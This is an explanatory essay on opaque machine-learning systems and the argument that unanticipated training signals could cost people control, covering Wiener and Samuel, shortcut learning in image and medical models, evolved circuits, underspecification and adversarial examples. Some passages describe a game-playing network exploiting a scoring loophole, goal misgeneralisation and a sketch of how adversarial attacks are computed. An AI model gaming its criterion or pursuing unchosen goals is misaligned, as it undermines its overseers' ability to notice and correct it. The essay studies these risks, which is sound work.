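# Black-box machine learning, unanticipated signals and the loss of human control

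## The argument and what is meant by a black box

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. People choose a measure of success and supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it scores well. Spam filters, credit scores, medical image readers and chatbots are all made this way. Because nobody wrote the rules, the program's makers often cannot explain how it gets from an input to an output. People call such a program a black box.

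One argument in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, holds that this ignorance could lead to people losing control of machines they have built. A program selected for its results may rely on any pattern that produces them, including ones its designers never thought of and ones no human can perceive. Its answers can then be correct by the measure used in training but wrong for the people they affect. If the program can also act on its own, it may come to pursue goals that nobody chose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The current version has more steps, some weaker than others.

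### A checkers player that learns

Wiener took his main example from checkers. The simplest kind of checkers program rates every legal move on a few factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. It multiplies each factor by a weight that the programmer sets, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a captured piece counts 1 point and each extra move available next turn counts 0.1. Move A captures a piece but leaves the machine with three fewer moves, so it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Move B captures nothing but opens up four more moves, so it scores 0.4. The program will always play A in that position, and the two weights the programmer chose explain why.

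A learning program stops playing from time to time and uses a record of past games to search for the weights that best separate wins from losses. It then resumes play with those weights. Suppose it arrives at 0.5 for a piece and 0.2 for mobility. Move A now scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and move B scores 0.8, so the program plays B. This preference for mobility over material came from the record of past games, and nobody programmed it in.

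The standard names for the factors, weights and record of games are features, parameters and training data. The training criterion is the score that training improves, here the fit to won games, and it may not match what the designers wanted. A modern neural network has the same parts but may have billions of parameters. The training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would improve the score, adjusts the parameter accordingly, and repeats this a very large number of times.

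The more important difference is that training also builds a neural network's features. Wiener's machine could weigh only the factors "which it has been given to consider", so its designers had a complete list of them. No such list exists for a neural network, which builds its features from raw material such as the pixels of a photograph or the text of a letter. The system can therefore pick up a signal that no one proposed. A signal here means any pattern in the input or the training data that carries information the system can use.

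Suppose the best players in the record all learned at one club, where the fashion was to keep pieces along the left edge of the board. The habit doesn't help them win, but it correlates with winning in the record, so weights that favour the left edge fit the record better, and training will produce them. The machine plays well enough against opponents like those in the record, but starts to lose when it meets players who know how to attack a crowded left edge. Engineers call such a difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift. Wiener described a similar problem for human chess players. As theory develops, games from an earlier stage become a worse guide, and a strong player has to judge how much to rely on them. He also reported a related weakness in the checkers machines of his day, which were clumsy in the end game because they kept using a single strategy,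 suited to a crowded board, when the board was nearly empty.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and what is left over

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016), calls a system a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how one becomes the other. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why they cannot tell, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) gives as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

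*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses "black box" to mean a program that is deliberately concealed. The black box "is a trade secret", and firms defend the secrecy by saying that loan or job applicants would otherwise game the system. Even a simple program can be opaque in this way. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, though he himself could simply read the program. Opacity due to technical illiteracy is also easy to remedy, at least in principle, because a person who cannot read code can hire someone who can.

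Cognitive mismatch is the opacity that remains even when a system is fully disclosed to an expert. HART, a tool that police used to assess the risk that a suspect would reoffend, has this opacity even though it is not a neural network. It consists of many hundreds of decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple tests. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) puts the number of decision points at nearly 4.5 million, each depending on the ones before it. A person can understand any single test, but no one could take in all the tests as an explanation of why HART rated one man a high risk. Burrell attributes this opacity to a mismatch between optimisation over a great many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, likewise sets aside secrecy and lay incomprehension and considers only the opacity that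 remains for a system's skilled creators.

According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the forms of opacity because they call for different remedies. A court order can reveal a trade secret, but it would not help a reader understand HART's 4.5 million decision points. The argument about hidden signals requires only cognitive mismatch, so from here on "black box" means a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal process they do not understand, even with access to it.

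Philosophers have tried to define this precisely. The best-known definition comes from Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) reproduces his 2009 wording, in which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature rules out knowing them. Beisbart asks which elements count as relevant. If they are large chunks of the computation, there are few of them and a scientist can know how each one came out, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek revised the definition so that a process is opaque if nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart finds this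 still too narrow and treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

Beisbart has simulations such as climate models in mind, but the proposal also fits neural networks rather well. An engineer could check any multiplication inside a network with a calculator and find it correct, yet still not know why all of them together produced the output "high risk".

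A machine learning system can also be opaque in two ways. Creel points out that such a system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Engineers wrote the first and know it well. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly separates prediction opacity, which concerns the finished system's outputs, from learning opacity, which concerns the process that produced the system. It traces learning opacity to features also found in complex natural systems, including feedback and sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In the checkers example, prediction opacity would mean not knowing why the machine played B, and learning opacity would mean not knowing why training settled on 0.2. Prediction opacity hides which signals a system relies on now, while learning opacity makes it hard to say which ones the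 next round of training will add.

Some writers make stronger claims about opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases where even the analysts "cannot possibly know what the system might do". Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not arise from the observer's limitations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Alvarado and Humphreys that networks may represent the world through features that no ordinary word describes, some of which may be permanently unknowable. Creel resists giving up on transparency so early, since partial transparency is often available where full transparency is not. How much interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal computations, has achieved is an empirical question. The argument about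 control requires only that people do not understand the system when they have to decide what to do about it, even if they could come to understand it later.

A more practical objection is that people rely on plenty of things they do not understand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that scientists may call a tool reliable under a specified range of conditions if it gives the right output consistently enough, whatever goes on inside it. This seems right, but the qualification about conditions is the most important part. A track record covers only cases where somebody could tell what the right output was. The checkers machine with the left-edge habit, for example, has an excellent record only until its opponents change.

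### Human brains are opaque too

Nobody can read a brain either. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that when a committee turns down a job applicant, its report mentions weak references or missing experience, never "the neural details of the committee members". Demanding more from a machine looks like a double standard, a worry the paper credits to John Zerilli and colleagues. The reasons people give are also not always the real ones. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on biases that invisibly influence human decisions.

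The same paper gives a partial answer. People have worked hard to find out how human decisions go wrong and to build institutions that catch the errors, but the corresponding work on algorithms is still under way. Meanwhile, according to the paper, those affected may never suspect that an algorithm's decision is wrong, and so never contest it.

A second difference, which matters more for hidden signals, is that people share their senses and most of their concepts. If an interviewer marks a candidate down for an accent, everyone else in the room can hear the accent and has a word for it, so a colleague can at least suspect the reason. The features a system learns in training may be ones that people cannot perceive or name, in which case they might not suspect that the system is using them.

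Still, the objection is partly right. People routinely give power to others whose minds are opaque, with safeguards such as elections, second opinions and courts of appeal, and this mostly works. Opacity alone is therefore not a disaster, so the case for danger depends on the rest of the argument.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener argued that machines can and do get past some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He was responding to the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people must therefore always be able to interfere with it.

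The argument begins with a checkers machine that learned. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. Those who had played against it found originality in its tactics and even in the way it weighted its strategy. With this kind of programming, the designer and operator lost "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reached its conclusions, and they might no longer know the real tactical purpose of many of its operations.

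He accepted that people might eventually understand every element of any machine's behaviour, but he worried that the machine might finish its task long before they did. Criticism would then be possible in theory but too late to matter. Creel, writing about science, objects to counting speed as part of opacity, since people can study a fast calculation once it is over. That is a fair point about explaining a result, but it does not help anyone who has to stop a machine while it is running.

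Wiener then argued that a switch to halt a machine is not enough, because its operators may lack the information they need to know when to use it. Human action depends on feedback, in which people act, observe the effect and adjust. He compared the operators with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient can no longer sense the body's position and so cannot stand. Ataxia, he wrote, can be "quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis". The distinction between having the power to intervene and knowing when to use it is probably the most useful idea in the article.

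The last part of the argument is that a machine may be given the wrong purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to decide when to launch weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

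In all these cases, people supply the bad purpose, through a careless order or a badly designed game. Wiener did not describe a machine that picks up a purpose from patterns nobody noticed. His checkers player could hardly have done so, because its list of factors was fixed.

### Samuel's reply, and what learning does to it

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes this passage, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same sentence with "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to show are those its programmer specified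 in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

He kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. This was a fairly reasonable judgment at a time when most working software still consisted of rules written by people.

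Samuel's reply is less convincing when applied to the left-edge habit. The programmer specified a procedure, fitting the weights to the record, and the habit follows from that procedure and the record. Samuel could call the habit a subsidiary intention, but then "intention" covers something the programmer never had in mind and would delete on discovering it. "Put in" is ambiguous in the same way. Everything in the machine did come from the program and the data, and Samuel is right that no magic is involved. But it does not follow that anybody knows what the data contained, and control requires that knowledge. The habit is not a malfunction either, because the program ran as written.

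His denial that the machine has a will is easier to defend. A checkers program with odd weights still only computes a number for each move. A system that pursues a goal across many situations requires more than odd weights, and learning alone does not supply what is missing.

Ten years earlier, Turing had addressed an older form of the same objection, Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He said that someone using a computer for ordinary calculation aims for a clear mental picture of its state at every moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He added that the teacher may still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent, which gives some support to people who trust testing.

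In the same pages, Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", and thought that a very large number of solutions would probably do so. He also noted that rewards and punishments can convey roughly no more information than the number of them given. Together, these remarks mean that a criterion usually leaves much of the learner's behaviour undecided. A player who understands checkers and one who keeps to the left edge can both satisfy a teacher who only counts wins, and the teacher cannot tell from the count which of them training has produced.

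### The five premises

The full argument starts from opacity and ends with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer notice, judge or correct what a system does in time to make a difference. Most of premises 1 and 5 and part of premise 3 come from Wiener. Premise 2 draws on Turing's picture of learning as search. Samuel's objection still has force against premise 4, and a person could accept the first three premises about a spam filter without being worried by them.

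1. Opacity: the people who build and use a learned system often do not understand how it reaches its outputs, even when they have full access to it.
2. Training rewards any useful signal: it strengthens whatever patterns improve the training criterion, whether or not the designers thought of them or could perceive them.
3. Reliance on such signals can yield outcomes that are correct by the training criterion and wrong for people.
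4. Such signals can also shape a system's goals, so that it competently pursues ends its designers did not choose.
5. People may fail to notice this, or to correct it, while correction is still possible.

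## Signals that the designers did not expect

The second premise, that training rewards any useful signal, is the easiest to test. A researcher can train a system, find out which patterns it relies on and compare them with the ones its designers expected. In many published cases the patterns differ, often because of something the designers could have checked for if they had thought of it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In a standard test, engineers set aside a random part of their data, train the system on the rest and score it on the part they set aside. This can reveal that a system has merely memorised its training examples, but it misses shortcuts because a random split leaves the same coincidental patterns in both parts.

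In a well-known example, a network recognises cows in meadows but not on a beach. To see how this can happen, suppose engineers want to tell cows from camels and have 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal, with grass behind 95% of the cows and sand behind 95% of the camels. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 photographs right, or 95%, and will do about as well on photographs set aside at random for testing. In a country where only 5% of cows stand on grass and 5% of camels on sand, the same rule scores 5%, far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

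A rule based on the animal's shape might also score 95% in training, the same as the background rule, because some of the animals are half hidden behind fences. A perfect shape rule would score 100%, but its whole advantage would come from the 50 photographs with misleading backgrounds. If every cow had stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule would have scored 100% too.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned where the objects were. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the task was about shape,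 though people take this for granted. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way.

Animals also use signals that people do not expect. Geirhos and colleagues report that rats once seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The story is an anecdote from a personal communication, but it illustrates how easily people assume that an animal or machine solves a problem the way they would.

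### Why the easy cue often wins

The fact that two rules fit the training data equally well does not explain why networks so often learn the unintended one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

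They built artificial datasets in which every example contained two cues, mixed together into a list of 100 numbers. In one set of experiments, the better cue alone gave the right answer 90% of the time and the worse cue 85% of the time, but the worse cue was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks relied on the worse, stronger cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models, which like Wiener's checkers machine only weight their inputs and add them up, had little of it.

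Hermann and colleagues found that when the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both indicated the answer, a standard image network favoured the circle if it was larger, even when it was less reliable. They also trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background partly predicted the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at classifying birds whose background indicated the wrong type.

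For a simple two-layer network, they derived a formula for this trade-off. The network relies more on the cue with the larger *a* × μ, where *a* is the cue's availability and μ measures its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network therefore favours the less predictive of these two cues once it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other. The proof relies on several approximations, so this figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for a large modern system, but the formula shows how a network can favour a cue that isn't the most reliable.

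In the cow photographs, grass fills much of the frame and looks about the same everywhere, whereas recognising a cow's outline means combining edges across many poses and angles. A network also tends to stop learning new features once the ones it has work, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common training criterion for classifiers encourages this. Once the network confidently classifies 950 photographs correctly from the background, those photographs contribute very little to further adjustments, and only the other 50 push it towards using shape.

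The second premise needs a qualification, because training favours useful patterns that are easy to extract and may leave better ones unused. Looking for the easy patterns first may not help designers predict which ones a model will use, since a pattern that is easy for a machine to extract may not be easy for a person to extract, or even notice.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

Two electronics experiments illustrate this well. They used artificial evolution instead of neural network training, but in both methods an automatic procedure keeps whatever scores well, regardless of how it works.

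In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set out to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can turn into different circuits by loading different strings of bits. He restricted the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and gave it no clock or outside components for timing the input. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

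A computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each string into the real chip, played the chip five bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then made a new set of 50 by keeping the best string and producing the rest from high-scoring strings, with some recombination and random changes. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit's output appeared perfect on an oscilloscope.

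Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He held cells at constant values one after another, leaving each one fixed if this made no difference to performance. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path through which they could influence the output. Fixing one cell's output severely disrupted the circuit, even though that output did not lead anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

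The circuit had also adapted to the conditions in which it evolved. It worked across the 10 °C temperature range that occurred during evolution, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 rounds of evolution restored perfect performance there.

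*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors. Layzell had found that rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation gave evolution nothing to start from, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seemed to be picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

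Other circuits from the same project depended on the laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply.

The experimenters knew a lot about electronics and had full access to the circuits, but they did not have a complete list of the physical effects a circuit could use. Bird and Layzell point out that this could not have happened in a simulation, because a simulation contains only the interactions its author put in. Wiener's checkers machine was similarly limited to its list of factors. A system that learns from raw data is closer to a circuit on a laboratory bench, because the data may contain traces of anything that was happening when someone collected it.

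### A bridge, a horse and three hospitals

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee by having it record how he steered. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports that the Humvee swerved when it came to a bridge, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. He had to test the network on many kinds of image to find out why. The network had been using the grass at the side of the road to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

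In a similar and much better-known story, a network that was supposed to detect tanks had learned to recognise the weather in the photographs. The story is best treated as an unverified legend, and the documented cases make it unnecessary.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two systems trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. One was an older type of image classifier and the other was a deep neural network. Both were very good at recognising horses by the standard test. The researchers then divided each system's output score among the pixels of the image to map which parts contributed most. These were the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they were in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag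 naming their source.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. Removing the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the tags were copyright marks that the organisers and participants of the image recognition challenge had overlooked for many years.

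The neural network also used a shortcut, partly recognising aeroplanes by the padding that engineers add to make photographs square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected the network's maps for all 20 types of object by hand, and found it later by grouping the maps automatically.

The stakes are higher in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a system gives a higher score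 to a random patient with pneumonia than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients. Within each hospital system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. So it probably read X-rays about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the 0.931 overstated how well it read them in all three places.

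These figures do not prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. To test this more carefully, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were divided between the two sites.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
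|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the diagnosis was correlated with the hospital, the better the networks did at the hospitals where they were trained. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, but the pattern at the original hospitals is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

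The researchers also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this ability to the pneumonia detector itself, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

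Even within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, another network could tell images from the emergency department and the inpatient wards apart with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the department to help predict the disease. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

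Published cases like these are not a fair sample, because researchers who find nothing odd have less to write about. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in performance outside the original hospitals in only three of five comparisons. A more basic objection to using shortcuts as evidence of danger is that a system that depends on grass or copyright tags is fragile, and one that breaks down when conditions change seems unlikely to escape human control.

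This is largely right for classifiers, but less so for systems that act. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network trained to play a pinball video game. Without using the flippers, the network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and kept nudging the table so that the ball passed back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have shut off after a few hard shoves, but the strategy worked extremely well in the game. An unanticipated signal or loophole can therefore make a system more effective at what its criterion measures. It is a separate question whether it also gives the system a goal that it would pursue elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

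### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that systems trained on the same data often use different shortcuts, so studying one copy may not show engineers how to fix the others. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data held out from training. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 3 and 7 solve it and so do 9 and 1.

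Training normally begins with random parameters, which depend on an arbitrary number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same data with different seeds. The copies scored about the same on the standard test. However, they often behaved differently in stress tests, which cover situations that matter in practice but are rare or absent in the standard test. This happened in every area the researchers tried, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

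In the cow example, training with one seed might produce a network that relies on shape, while another seed produces one that relies on grass. Both score 95%, but reversing the pairing of animals and backgrounds would leave the first at 95% and drop the second to 5%.

Variation between copies distinguishes underspecification from another kind of failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that are not visible in the image, so the model with the best possible score on that data would have to use them. Retraining with a new seed would not help, and the engineers would need different data. When a procedure is underspecified, a good rule scores as well as the flawed ones, but training may not produce it.

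Suppose a hospital thoroughly tests and approves a model in March, and the supplier retrains it in April on the same data with a new seed. The April model can have the same score but rely on different shortcuts, so the March approval is weaker evidence about it than one would think.

If some of the models that score equally well already behave well, engineers can choose among them without giving up accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that imposing the right behaviour need not reduce the standard score. The most direct kind of stress test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes. For example, an engineer could paste the same cow onto grass and onto sand to see whether a classifier relies on the background. But engineers have to suspect a signal before they can test for it this way, so they would not know to test for an unanticipated one.

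### Whether more data helps

Collecting more data of the same kind does little to solve this problem. A million more photographs from the same meadows and deserts would still show grass behind 95% of the cows. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that shortcut opportunities do not disappear just because a dataset gets larger.

Broader data is more promising, and the best argument for it is probably that it can weaken shortcuts nobody has noticed. Photographs from many countries, for example, would include cows on beaches without anyone planning it. But broader data can also create shortcuts. In the pneumonia study, combining data from two hospitals created the hospital shortcut, which could not exist in data from one, and made the internal test score much more misleading. Yet the combined network also had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained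 at one site, although these differences are within the margin of error. The researchers removed the advantage of identifying the hospital by balancing the rate of pneumonia between the two, but they could do that only because they had thought of the problem.

Thompson similarly proposed evolving his circuits on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would survive. He thought this had a good chance of working but wasn't certain, since nobody could test the circuits under every combination of conditions.

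Language models also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite work on BERT, an early language model trained on a large body of general text. On a test of reasoning about arguments, BERT did better than chance partly by using the presence of the word "not" as a cue, and its score fell to chance once researchers removed such cues. Its general training had not prevented it from relying on them. But BERT is tiny compared with current models, so this result is weak evidence about how often they use shortcuts.

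More recently, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a broadly trained model receives further training on narrower data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, they added a faint texture to photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then trained simple classifiers on top of existing image networks, some of which had learned from very large and varied collections, and tested them on photographs where the texture matched the wrong object.

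When the texture had matched the object in only 10% of the later training data, which is no better than chance, the classifiers named the right object in 57% of these photographs. When it had matched 75% of the time, they were right in 45%. When it had always matched, they were right in 11% and named the object suggested by the texture in 86%. Broad earlier training did not stop the classifiers from relying on texture, but a moderate number of counterexamples in the later data prevented most of this.

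Park and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, first on data with an uninformative texture and then on data where the texture always matched the label. The first stage helped initially, but accuracy on the conflicting photographs fell from 31% to 5% after one pass through the second set of data, and to zero after 48 passes. These were small image classifiers with artificial textures, so the figures do not carry over to large language models or agents. The results suggest that engineers should check for shortcuts after every stage of training, because a later stage can undo the benefit of an earlier one.

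## Signals that people cannot perceive

An imperceptible signal is one that people cannot pick out with their own senses or judgement, even when told to look closely. The copyright tag in the horse photographs had only been overlooked, and anyone could see it once somebody pointed it out.

Much of the evidence that learned systems use such signals comes from attempts to fool them.

### Adversarial examples

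An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a system gets it wrong. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that correctly classifies a photograph of an elephant, then confidently labels it a clock after a subtle change. A person who noticed the change at all might take it for a harmless flaw in the image.

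Attackers usually make adversarial examples with the same kind of calculation that training uses, but they adjust the image and keep the network's parameters fixed. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the network's score for a chosen label, such as "clock". The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score and repeats the process, keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. A common limit is 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, or about 3%.

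Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran ten rounds of this attack on a network trained on small photographs. The network gave the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time. A new network with the same design but different random starting parameters gave that answer for 52.1% of the same altered images. An attack that only exploited a quirk of the first network should rarely work on another, so the high rate suggests that both networks had learned something from the data that people do not see.

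### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks learn patterns that do predict the right answer but are easy to reverse, and that adversarial attacks reverse them.

Their definitions concern a network that sorts images into two classes. In them, x is an image and y is its class, either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. E stands for the average over all images, and δ for a change the attacker is allowed to make.

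- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is greater than 0. This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the class.
- A ρ-useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is greater than 0 and "min" means that the attacker makes the most damaging change to each image.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but its average under attack falls below 0.

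Ordinary training gives weight to features that help a classifier predict, regardless of how robust they are. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

A pattern can be highly predictive and yet too faint for people to see. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains how with an artificial dataset. Suppose, in round numbers, that every image contains 10,000 independent cues. Each cue is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the true class. A single cue points to the right class about 51% of the time, so someone recording only that cue would need several thousand images to distinguish it from chance.

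Averaging all 10,000 values leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √10,000, or 100, to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A network can easily do this calculation, which a person can't do by looking at the image.

An attacker then shifts every cue by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This is only 6% of a cue's normal variation, so no single cue looks unusual. But the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. Under the definitions, the usefulness of the average (once scaled to a variance of 1) falls from about 0.95 to −0.95.

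Tsipras and colleagues also gave each image one strong cue, which equals +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that used only this cue would score 95% with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary images, a classifier must rely on the weak cues. They prove that a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary images, so one that errs on 1% of ordinary images can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

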